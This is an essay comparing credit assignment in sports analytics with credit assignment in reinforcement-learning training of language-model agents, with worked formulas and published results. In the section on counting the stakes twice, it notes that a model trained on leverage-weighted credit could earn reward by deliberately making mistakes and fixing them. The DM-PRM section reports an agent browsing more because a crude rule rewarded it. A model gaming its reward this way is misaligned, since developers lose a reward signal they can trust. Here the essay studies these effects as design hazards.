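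Birnbaum answered by simulating players with clutch ability. When that ability had a standard deviation of 30 points, the single-season test detected it in 11 of 14 trials. At 15 points, the single-season test usually missed it, but the pooled test almost always found it. At 10 points, even the pooled test found it in only 3 of 19 trials. So the evidence rules out a large clutch skill but not a tiny one. The data even faintly suggest a tiny one, since 12 of Birnbaum's 14 correlations were positive, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the pairs were independent.

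Later studies had similar results. In *A revised look at clutch hitting*, Mains describes an analysis with Palmer, reported in Baseball Prospectus, of 8,963 seasons by regular batters since the Second World War. They found no evidence that clutch hitting is a repeatable skill, although some seasons were extreme. In 2017, for example, Aaron Judge batted .219 in high-leverage situations and .298 otherwise. FanGraphs' *The Most Important Thing About Clutch* also finds no relationship between a team's clutch performance in the first half of a season and in the second.

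Fox Sports' *Evidence that 'clutch' actually might exist* objects that analysts may have measured clutch hitting badly. That is possible, but Birnbaum's measure is quite different from Cramer and Palmer's, and neither shows much lasting clutch ability. Credit for timely hits is therefore a fair record of what a hitter did, but it is nearly useless for predicting how he will hit in later clutch situations.

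### Basketball credit that depends on the moment

Ignoring when an action happens can also mislead. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (Deshpande and Jensen, 2016) compares two stretches of play that a rating based on points treats as equally bad, because the home team's lead shrinks by five points in each. In the last minute of the first half, a fall from 5 points to 0 lowers the team's chance of winning from 72% to 56%. In the last minute of the game, a fall from 30 points to 25 leaves the chance at 100%.

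Deshpande and Jensen split the 2013–14 season into 35,799 periods between substitutions and estimated how much each of 488 players changed his team's chance of winning, allowing for who else was on the court. DeAndre Liggins played 84 seconds all season, in which he made one shot and took one rebound while his team was already 96.7% likely to win. He scored 129 on a popular efficiency rating that averages 15 per player, but Deshpande and Jensen's score for him was close to zero.

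Their estimates are imprecise, however. The 95% interval for LeBron James's rank ran from 3rd to 317th. The researchers also say the figures measure past contributions, not ability, and are unsuitable for forecasting because the situations a player appears in can change from season to season and even week to week. To compare players more fairly, they match those who played in similar situations. James's closest match was DeAndre Jordan, and James had the larger estimated effect in 884 of 1,000 draws from the model.

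### The NBA's Leverage Score

The National Basketball Association's Leverage Score compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, built it with the league and gives this example. A team has a 50% chance of winning before a shot. The chance rises to 60% if the shot goes in and falls to 48% if it misses. Before-and-after credit for making the shot is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points, while the Leverage Score uses the gap between the two outcomes, 60 − 48 = 12 percentage points.

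If those are the only two outcomes, the three figures also imply the chance $p$ of scoring:

$$0.50 = 0.60\,p + 0.48\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

That is low for a professional shot, so the numbers are probably illustrative. In the company's other example, making a contested three-pointer adds 4.2 points and missing it would subtract 1.8, which implies a more realistic 30% chance of making the shot.

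Before-and-after credit is +10 for a made shot and −2 for a miss, so it averages zero over many such shots. The gap between a make and a miss is 12 points whether or not the shot goes in. If the system deducted the full 12 points for a miss, a player who took this shot would lose 8 points on average, even if it was the best option available.

The gaps also don't add up to the game's result. For a team that starts at 50% and wins, before-and-after credits always sum to 50 percentage points. Replacing the 10 points for this shot with 12 raises the total to 52, and each further replacement changes it.

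An easy lay-up and a difficult long-range shot can have the same gap, so the system uses expected field goal percentage to separate good finishing from good preparation. This measure estimates a shot's difficulty from its location, the nearby defenders and the shooter's skill. The shooter gets most of the credit for a difficult shot, but when the shot is open, more goes to the player who created the chance by passing, screening or drawing defenders away. All ten players on the court receive some share of the credit.

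Before-and-after credit can make a similar division without a separate rule. Suppose a pass finds an open team-mate and raises the chance of scoring from one in six to one in two. The team's chance of winning rises from 50% to 54%, so the passer gets 4 percentage points of credit. If the team-mate then scores, the chance of winning rises to 60%, and the scorer gets the other 6.

The company's account gives no accuracy figures for the win probabilities and no evidence that the shares are right. The company says it runs new versions alongside the current one before release, without publishing their output. This tests them on live games but can't show who deserved the credit. The underlying model was trained on about 500,000 possessions, but from only about 3,700 games, so it has the same shortage of independent results as the football models.

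### Counting the stakes twice

When a developer trains a model on changes in state value, the stakes are already part of the credit. Suppose a model chooses between a good option and a bad one, and the choice changes its chance of success by $g$. If it picks the good option with probability $p$, the two advantages are $(1-p)g$ and $-pg$, just as for the basketball shot. The policy gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. It pushes the model towards the good option with strength

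$$p(1-p)\,g$$

With $p = 0.5$, a choice worth 0.4 gets a push of 0.1 and a choice worth 0.1 gets a push of 0.025, so four times the stakes already gets four times the push. Leverage is also proportional to $g$, so multiplying the advantages by leverage would make the ratio sixteen to one.

More generally, a weight $w(s)$ that depends only on the state changes the policy gradient to

$$\sum_s d(s)\,w(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

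where $d(s)$ is how often the policy reaches state $s$. If the advantages are accurate and the weights positive, training still favours the same actions in each state. For a model with separate parameters for every state, the weights would change only how fast it learned each decision. Language models share parameters between states, so improving one decision can worsen another, and the weights affect which one wins. The update then no longer follows the gradient of the success rate. A weight of zero removes a state's decisions from training, though they may still change through the shared parameters.

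Training a model to maximise the sum of the weighted credits is riskier. Suppose a model makes a mistake that lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, then brings it back to 0.9 at a moment with twice the leverage. The unweighted credits, −0.4 and +0.4, add up to zero, but the weighted credits, −0.4 and +0.8, add up to +0.4, so the model could increase its reward by making mistakes and fixing them when leverage is higher.

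Weighting makes more sense under GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, however much was at stake. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a suitable weight, called a token's *forking value*, $\nu$. It is the variance of the chance of success over the tokens the model might write next. This equals leverage squared, if leverage means the standard deviation of the change in the chance of success instead of its average size. The forking values along an answer add up, on average, to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the chance of success at the start.

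Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of success and is equally likely to write a token that raises it to 0.7 or one that lowers it to 0.3. The forking value is 0.2² = 0.04. Among successful answers, 70% contain the good token and 30% the bad one, so the average true credit is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is the forking value divided by the initial 0.5 chance of success. Weighting the shared reward by forking value therefore approximates the credit that value differences would give directly, so a developer who already has those differences doesn't need the weight.

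### Is entropy a good stand-in for leverage?

Measuring forking values takes many rollouts, so developers often use entropy, which the model's own probabilities provide at almost no cost. A token's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of writing token $v$ next. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain what to write and high when it is torn between many options.

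A near-certain token can't change the chance of success much, so low entropy is good evidence of low leverage. High entropy shows only that leverage is possible. For example, entropy is high when a model gives "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities, even if both lead to the same answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this limit in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. The information that a token carries about the final reward can't exceed the token's entropy, so entropy is an upper limit on credit, not an estimate of it. Entropy also doesn't show whether the chosen token was good or bad, which training has to learn from the reward.

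Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained three models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They compared this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on every token. These are average accuracies, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
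| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. The models trained on high-entropy tokens also wrote longer answers, which may account for part of their gains.

Zhao and colleagues tried the same idea on Qwen3-8B-Base, with mixed results. Using Wang and colleagues' released training script, it beat DAPO on the AIME competitions but not on MATH500. They then applied the selection rule within their own DAPO set-up, choosing the top 20% either from the whole batch or separately from each answer:

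| Tokens used | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20% of the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each answer | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

Zhao and colleagues explain that ranking across the batch shifts credit between answers. A short, confident right answer can lose all its tokens while a long, hesitant wrong one keeps most of its own. The results come from single runs, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the comparison group matters as much as the entropy.

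Their own method ranks the tokens within each answer by entropy and gradually reduces their weight as entropy falls. Averaged over three runs, it beat DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH500 and by 10.5 and 9.1 on the two AIME tests, though it trained on about twice as many tokens. In a single run with random ranks, the lead shrank to between 1 and 4 points, so most of the benefit came from the entropy ordering.

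Zhao and colleagues also checked entropy against forking values measured with rollouts. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy held 68% of the total forking value in correct answers and 63% in wrong ones. For this model, then, high-entropy tokens hold most of the leverage on average, but entropy is a less reliable guide to any single token. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning, and that many only vary the wording or the details of a calculation. Tokens that aren't used for planning can still have leverage, since a slip in arithmetic can also decide an answer, but much of the wording probably makes no difference. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus among earlier studies on whether high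 entropy marks real forks or just uncertainty.

Entropy, like changes in state value, misses mistakes that a model makes almost every time. Baseball's leverage index avoids this problem because it assumes average players, so a bases-loaded at-bat gets the same weight even if the batter always strikes out in that situation.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents that answer questions by searching the web. They measured a state's *criticality* as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent resamples its action there and then takes its most likely action at every later step. They tested 294 states from 70 tasks. In more than half, the choice of action had almost no effect on the final reward, while about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. Critical states tended to have higher entropy than non-critical ones, but the two groups overlapped a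 lot. The reported effect size means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen critical state had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-critical one about 71% of the time.

CARL uses entropy to decide where to try alternative actions, then credits each action with the change in expected reward. It excludes from the update any state where it tried only one action. It doesn't multiply the credit by entropy, which would count the stakes twice.

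For an agent with 4 billion parameters and up to 32 actions per attempt, CARL updated the policy on 72% fewer actions than GRPO, 32.0 per task instead of 115.2. But the agent took more actions while collecting data, 141.3 per task instead of 115.2, so total computation didn't fall by 72%. The agent's average score for matching the reference answers rose from 57.4 to 59.2.

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with a limit of 10 actions per attempt:

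| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.4 |
| Updates on all actions | 57.5 |
| Alternatives tried at random states | 56.2 |
| Final result as the credit for every selected action | 52.9 |

Choosing states by entropy added 2.2 points, and leaving out the low-entropy states added 0.9 points. Crediting each action with its own change in expected reward added 5.5 points.

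## How is credit adjusted for teammates, opponents and roles?

A running play in American football depends on the linemen who block for the runner, who almost never touch the ball. It also depends on the quarterback's handoff, the defence and the choice of play, as Yurko and colleagues point out. An analyst who gives the runner the whole change in expected points will overrate an ordinary runner behind good blockers. The NBA's Leverage Score splits the credit for a basket between the shooter and the player who created the chance, but it needs a rule for how much each player gets. Adjusted plus-minus instead estimates each player's effect by comparing results when different players are on the court.

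### A regression on who was playing

A basketball player's plus-minus is the points his team scores while he is on the court minus the points it concedes in that time. It covers everything he does, including defending and moving without the ball, but it also credits him with what his teammates do. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) notes that two players may have the same total despite contributing very differently, because one of them played alongside stars.

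The economist Dan Rosenbaum published an adjusted version in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* (2004). The analyst divides every game into stretches between substitutions and fits one equation to all of them:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in H} \beta_j - \sum_{k \in A} \beta_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the home team's margin in a stretch, $H$ and $A$ are the five home and five away players, $\beta_0$ is the home advantage and $\varepsilon$ is chance. Each $\beta_j$ is a player's effect on the margin when the other nine players stay the same, so the equation adjusts for opponents as well as team-mates. In ice hockey, *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) also adjusts for the part of the rink where a player's shift began.

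The method has trouble separating the effects of players who usually appear together. Suppose Adams and Brown share ten equally long stretches, which their team wins by six points on average, and everyone else on the court has an effect of zero. Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses ratings $a$ and $b$ to minimise $10(6-a-b)^2$. Any two ratings that add up to 6 fit perfectly, including 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 10 and −4. More games with the same pairing would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't help divide it between the two players.

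Ridge regression adds a penalty for large ratings. With a penalty of 4 times the sum of their squares, the analyst minimises

$$10(6-a-b)^2 + 4(a^2+b^2)$$

and the answer is 2.5 for each player. The table shows what happens if Brown also plays two stretches without Adams:

| Brown's two stretches without Adams | Least squares: Adams, Brown | Ridge: Adams, Brown |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any two ratings that add up to 6 | 2.5, 2.5 |
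| Won by 1 point on average | 5.0, 1.0 | 2.7, 2.2 |
| Won by 9 points on average | −3.0, 9.0 | 1.5, 4.0 |

Least squares separates the players using only those two stretches, so a few lucky shots can make Adams look like a liability instead of a star. Ridge ratings change much less. The penalty is equivalent to starting with the belief that players' effects follow a bell curve centred on zero and updating it with the results.

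Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, tested the ratings on games the model hadn't seen, and ridge nearly doubled their predictive accuracy. This is good evidence that the ratings are less noisy, but it can't confirm the equal split between Adams and Brown, because if they always play together, every split with the same sum gives the same predictions. The equal split comes from the penalty. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) considers it right for two central defenders who always play together, and notes that the lasso, a different penalty, would tend to pick one and ignore the other.

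### Passers, receivers and positions

Yurko and colleagues couldn't run this regression for football, because the NFL's public data didn't list everyone on the field. For a pass, the data named the passer, the intended receiver and any defender who made the tackle or the interception. The researchers therefore divided the value of a pass, $\delta$, among the passer, the receiver and the opposing defence as a unit:

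$$\delta_i = Q_{q[i]} + C_{c[i]} + F_{v[i]} + X_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

$Q$, $C$ and $F$ are the effects of the quarterback, the receiver and the defence on play $i$, and $X_i$ describes the circumstances of the play, such as whether a defender hit the quarterback. The model can separate a quarterback's effect from a receiver's because the quarterback also throws to other receivers.

This is a multilevel model, which treats each quarterback's effect as a draw from one bell curve and each receiver's as a draw from another. It pulls every estimate towards the average for its group, most strongly for players with few plays. Suppose the variance from play to play is 50 times the variance between receivers. Ignoring the other terms, the estimate keeps $n/(n+50)$ of a receiver's observed difference from the average after $n$ passes, which is a sixth after 10 passes and two-thirds after 100. Ridge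 regression works similarly, but the multilevel model estimates how much to shrink from the variation within and between players.

The researchers fitted the model twice, once to the value a pass gained through the air and once to the value the receiver added after the catch, so that the passer and receiver share credit for both. An incomplete pass enters both fits at its full value, which emphasises accuracy but means that the credits no longer add up to the value of the play. For running plays, the researchers replaced the missing linemen with seven lanes per team, such as "left end" or "right guard". A good lane shows that someone blocked well there but doesn't identify the player.

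The effects still aren't a fair comparison between positions, since a quarterback handles the ball far more often than any receiver. A team that loses its quarterback also has to replace him with another quarterback, and can't use an average football player. Measures of wins above replacement (WAR) therefore compare each player with someone in the same position whom a team could easily get. Yurko and colleagues counted three running backs per team, or 96 in all, as regular NFL players in that role. They gave every running back with fewer carries the same label and estimated one effect for the whole group. A player's value is then

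$$\text{attempts} \times (\text{player's effect} - \text{replacement's effect})$$

which they convert from points to wins. They compare players with replacements because an average player is still useful. If a replacement passer loses 0.1 points per attempt relative to the average, an average passer who makes 500 attempts is worth 50 points above replacement, although he is worth nothing above average.

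### Difficulty, kinds of action and other agents

Language model training has a rough equivalent for each adjustment:

| Sport | Language model | How to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the opponent | Difficulty of the problem | Compare attempts at the same problem |
| Position | Kind of action, such as a search or a purchase | Compare the action with others of its kind |
| Team-mates | Other agents working on the task | Give each agent its own baseline, or remove one and see what changes |

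The pairings are analogies, but published methods make all three adjustments. GRPO's group average already adjusts for difficulty.

If advantages were exact, they would not need a separate adjustment for a problem's difficulty or the kind of action. The state value is already low on a hard problem, and the advantages of the actions available in any state average zero under the current policy. Adjusting for the kind of action matters when a scorer rates each step directly instead of measuring how much it changes the chance of success.

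### DM-PRM

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, December 2026) uses such a scorer. Its method, DM-PRM, sends the record of an attempt to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. The question for each step is whether it made progress towards completing the task. DM-PRM uses no step labels and trains neither Jev nor a value network.

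The policy has 1.5 billion parameters and makes eight attempts at each task. DM-PRM standardises the scores within each task and adds them to the ordinary GRPO credit:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that step $k$ of attempt $i$ made progress, $\mu$ is the baseline, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all scores for the task, and $w$ is the weight of the step credit. The 0.1 prevents tiny differences between scores from turning into large credits.

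Fan and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |

The gain in familiar rooms has a 95% interval of 17 to 30 points and appeared in all three training runs. This is partly because DM-PRM can learn from failed attempts. In the first round of ALFWorld training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 groups, so the outcomes gave GRPO no training signal for those tasks. The scorer could still rate opening the fridge as more useful than repeating a command that did nothing.

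The WebShop result needs more caution because most of the shopping goals in the standard test also occur in training. On goals held out of training, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each method. The scoring calls to Jev cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run, and the whole run took less time than one with plain GRPO because the agent learned to finish tasks in fewer steps.

Step credit from a poor source lowered the agent's success rate. Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and wasn't an exact repeat. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The agent looked around more often because the rule gave it credit for doing so.

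### Why the agent would have learned to browse

An untrained WebShop agent is decent at searching but bad at buying, because it usually picks the wrong product. The scorer therefore gives its searches higher scores than its purchases. The table shows the average scores from the first round of training. The credits are calculated as if a single task had these averages and an invented standard deviation of 0.25.

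| Action | Average score | Credit against all steps | Credit against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going back to search | 0.47 | +1.08 | 0 |
| Searching | 0.46 | +1.04 | 0 |
| Opening a product | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Selecting an option | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Buying | 0.08 | −0.48 | 0 |
| All steps | 0.20 | | |

The low scores for buying are reasonable, since most of the purchases were wrong. But subtracting one common average from every step teaches the agent to avoid buying in general and favor searching, even though it can't complete a shopping task without buying something. In a pilot run with this baseline, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three rounds.

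Fan and colleagues fixed this by giving each kind of action its own baseline, as WAR does for positions. A kind combines a type of page with a type of action, so buying from a product page is one kind and opening a product from a results page is another. Suppose a purchase scores 0.20 when the average purchase scores 0.08. The common baseline would give it no credit, but the new one gives it +0.48 because it was better than the average purchase. The agent therefore learns to buy better products without learning to buy less often. In the pilot runs, purchases didn't fall with this baseline.

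When a click does nothing, Fan and colleagues compare it with the most common kind of real action on that page. If these clicks counted as a separate kind of action, their average credit would be zero and training wouldn't discourage them.

The researchers kept the shared baseline for ALFWorld, where it pushed the agent in a useful direction. Picking up an object scored 0.37 on average and looking around scored 0.09, against 0.15 for all steps. The rise from 66.3% to 90.0% is therefore not evidence for or against separate baselines for each kind of action. Before any training, they check whether the actions that complete a task score above or below the overall average, and choose the baseline accordingly.

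Comparing actions only with their own kind also discards useful information. The credits for each kind add up to zero within a task, so they can't teach the agent that it searches too often or should buy sooner. Only the outcome reward can teach that, and it has little to compare when every attempt fails, as all eight did in 14 of the 16 groups in the first round of WebShop training. Nor do separate baselines discourage a useless kind of action as a whole, because its better examples earn positive credit. With ALFWorld's common baseline, which compares different kinds of action, looking around and similar idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

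A rare action may get no credit. If only one of the eight attempts includes a purchase, that purchase is compared with an average of only itself, so its credit is zero whether it was right or wrong. The pilot run started with only two or three purchases per group. Dividing actions into narrower kinds would make such cases more common, and using broader kinds would bring back the preference for browsing.

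### A scorer that knows how the attempt ended

DM-PRM gives its scorer the attempt's outcome, success or failure. In WebShop, the scorer's question includes the rule that if the purchase matched the instruction, the agent was right to open that product. Having the outcome helps the scorer find the step that mattered, but hindsight can also lead it to give a sensible search too little credit because of a later mistake, or a lucky guess too much. The outcome also counts twice, once in GRPO's credit and again through the step scores.

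Fan and colleagues checked whether the scores merely repeat the outcome. Over the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome explained 7%. Actions without effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts. This evidence is fairly convincing for ALFWorld, but they report no such figures for WebShop, where the outcome probably influences the scores more. In one pair of attempts at the same shopping task, the purchase scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. The two purchases were different and may have deserved those scores, but a scorer that copied the outcome would also produce this gap.

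Even a copied result could be useful here, because it would put the blame on the purchase instead of spreading it over every step. But it would add no independent judgement of whether the purchase looked sensible at the time. The ablations change the source, weight and wording of the credit, but Jev sees the result in all of them, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on seeing it.

### Agents that share one reward

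When several agents work on a task, a single final reward, like a basketball team's margin, doesn't show how much each one contributed. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a verifier decides whether more evidence is needed, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. Ordinary GRPO compares every agent's work with the same group average, even though the verifier may call the search agent only in some attempts.

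Suppose the system makes five attempts at a question. It searches in three of them and succeeds once, and it succeeds in both attempts without a search. The group's mean reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so the search agent's credits are +0.82, −1.22 and −1.22, which average −0.54. Dr. MAS uses only the steps where an agent was active:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R_i$ is the final reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over agent $k$'s steps. If the search agent acted once in each of its three attempts, its mean reward is 0.33 and its credits are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, which average to zero.

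The adjustment also keeps updates to a similar size. With the shared baseline, the typical squared size of an agent's update is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the whole group. An agent whose rewards differ a lot from the group's can therefore receive sudden large updates. With its own mean and standard deviation, the ratio is always 1.

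In one experiment, each of the three agents had its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. With a shared baseline, the system stopped calling its search agent and averaged only 28.0% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks. Giving each agent its own mean raised accuracy to 39.1%, giving each its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, and doing both raised it to 43.8%. Most of that gain came from avoiding the collapse, because a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO scored 42.1%. When the three agents shared one model, Dr. MAS raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.5%.

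Dr. MAS doesn't work out which agent helped. If two agents each act once in every attempt, their rewards are the same, with the same mean and standard deviation, so they always get identical credit, just as ridge gave Adams and Brown the same rating. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that dividing credit across agents and turns remains unsolved.

### Removing one contributor at a time

Developers can do something about this that basketball analysts can't. They can remove an agent from a finished attempt and see whether the answer changes. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, extends this idea to every possible combination of contributors. It is the average amount that a contributor adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble:

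$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the full group of $n$ contributors, $S$ is a subgroup without contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward that $S$ would earn alone. The values add up to the full group's reward when an empty group earns nothing. Removing each contributor once from the full group is cheaper, but it can give quite different answers:

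| Two agents who together earn a reward of 1 | Credit from removing each one | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either could have done the task alone | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Neither could have done it alone | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley values to the parts of a text. They replace some of the words, phrases or sentences with blanks and use a reward model to score what remains. Twenty parts have more than a million possible combinations, so they approximate the values by treating groups of related parts as blocks. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of doubling with each new one.

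Because the credits add up to the reward for the whole text, they don't change which text earns the most. For a model that writes positive film reviews, SCAR raised the average reward from 6.86 to 9.27. Spreading the reward evenly over the tokens raised it to 7.73, so about a third of the gain didn't require knowing which words helped. On a summarising task, SCAR with single tokens gained less reward per hour of computing than a method that needs less computing and uses the reward model's attention weights, but SCAR with phrases gained more.

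SCAR also assumes that a reward model can sensibly score text with parts missing. Cao and colleagues point out that this assumption may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where a checker looks only at the final answer. Such a checker would accept any fragment containing the right answer, so all the credit would go to the line with the answer and none to the reasoning.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for assigning credit when a planner gives subtasks to workers. Its name refers to Shapley values, but it calculates a worker's credit by masking that worker's contribution, keeping the rest of the attempt, and comparing the two final results. The planner's share is based on the average positive credit of its workers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. This gain is uncertain because the test had only 200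 questions, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 3.5 points. The time per training batch rose from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Removing any one of the other calls made no difference to the result. Some of those calls were surely useless, but SHARP can't distinguish them from calls in which two workers found the same crucial fact, because the answer would be the same without either one. Each credit also compares just two right-or-wrong results, so it is as noisy as any estimate from a single rollout.

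SHARP credits a worker by comparing the system's results with and without that worker, whereas WAR compares a player with an ordinary replacement. Under SHARP's method, a worker that looks up an easy fact gets full credit if the system fails when that worker is removed, even if any basic search tool would have found the same page. Developers could follow WAR by substituting a basic worker instead of removing the original one. This proposal is an analogy from sports, and SHARP's experiments don't test it.

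## Does a score measure the same thing from one season to the next?

A rating that allows for team-mates and position can still be mostly luck, or can change as soon as the player joins another club. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, proposed three ways to test a sports statistic, which they call meta-metrics:

- *Discrimination* is the share of the differences between players in one season that isn't chance.
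- *Stability* is how far the statistic stays the same for a player across seasons, after the analyst removes chance variation.
- *Independence* is the share of a statistic's variation that other statistics can't predict.

### Splitting the variance

The simplest version writes player $p$'s figure in season $s$ as a sum:

$$X_{sp} = \mu + Z_s + Z_p + Z_{sp} + \varepsilon_{sp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $Z_s$ is a change that affects the whole league, such as a new rule. $Z_p$ is the player's lasting difference from the average. $Z_{sp}$ is a change peculiar to that player in that season, perhaps because of an injury, a summer's practice or new team-mates. The last term, $\varepsilon_{sp}$, is the luck that would disappear if the season went on forever. If the four terms have variances $\sigma_S^2$, $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_{SP}^2$ and $\tau^2$, then

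$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{SP}^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{SP}^2 + \tau^2} \qquad\qquad \text{stability} = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{SP}^2}$$

In an invented example, a statistic has a player variance of 6, a player-by-season variance of 2, a season variance of 0 and a chance variance of 4. Its discrimination is 8/12, or 0.67, so a third of the variance between players within a season is chance. Its stability is 6/8, or 0.75, so a quarter of the remaining variance doesn't carry over from season to season.

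Analysts more often report the plain correlation between one season and the next, which here is 6/12, or 0.50. When the season variance is zero, this correlation is discrimination multiplied by stability, so it can't show which of the two is low:

| Invented statistic | Player | Player-by-season | Chance | Discrimination | Stability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
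| Steady players, much luck | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Changing players, no luck | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A longer season would improve the correlation for the steady players, but it would do nothing for the changing ones.

To estimate the chance variance, Franks and colleagues use a bootstrap that draws whole games from each team's season. They recalculate every player's figures for each redrawn season, and the variance of a player's recalculated figures estimates the luck in his real one. The two measures are then

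$$\text{discrimination} = 1 - \frac{B}{V_{\text{between}}} \qquad\qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{within}} - B}{V_{\text{total}} - B}$$

where $B$ is the average bootstrap variance, $V_{\text{between}}$ the variance between players in one season, $V_{\text{within}}$ the average variance of one player's figures across seasons, and $V_{\text{total}}$ the variance over all players and seasons. In the example, these are 4, 12, 6 and 12, which give 0.67 and 0.75 again.

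The bootstrap can't separate a player's skill from the help of team-mates who played with him all year, because every redrawn season contains the same team-mates. Their help therefore counts towards discrimination, and it lowers stability only if the team-mates change.

To measure independence, Franks and colleagues first convert every statistic to a bell curve according to its ranks, so that unusual distributions don't distort the correlations. They then calculate $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of a statistic's variance that the other statistics predict. If two ratings have a correlation of 0.9, each has an independence of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 given the other.

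### Seventy basketball statistics and forty from hockey

Franks and colleagues applied the measures to 70 statistics from the NBA and 40 from the National Hockey League, all from 2000 onwards. The basketball results fall into a few groups:

| Statistic | Discrimination | Stability | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebounds, blocks, assists | High | High | They largely reflect a player's position |
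| Free-throw percentage | Fairly low | High | Team-mates and age hardly affect it |
| Totals that depend on minutes played | High | Lower | Injuries change the minutes |
| Three-point percentage | Lowest of all | Lowest of all | Players differ little, and team-mates create the open shots |

More than half the variation in three-point percentage between players in a season was chance. Chance can have this large an effect even when each player takes 200 shots. Suppose players' true percentages have a standard deviation of 3 points. Over 200 shots, a 36% shooter's observed percentage has a standard error of 3.4 points, so discrimination, the share of variance that comes from true differences between players, is about 3²/(3² + 3.4²) = 0.44.

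Franks and colleagues improved both scores by shrinking each season's percentage towards the player's career average:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{shots made} + r \times \text{career average}}{\text{shots taken} + r}$$

The data determine $r$, which is large for players whose ability varies little between seasons. For example, if $r$ were 300, a player with a career average of 36% who made 45 of 100 shots would get an estimate of 38%. If he made 270 of 600, also 45%, the estimate would be 42%.

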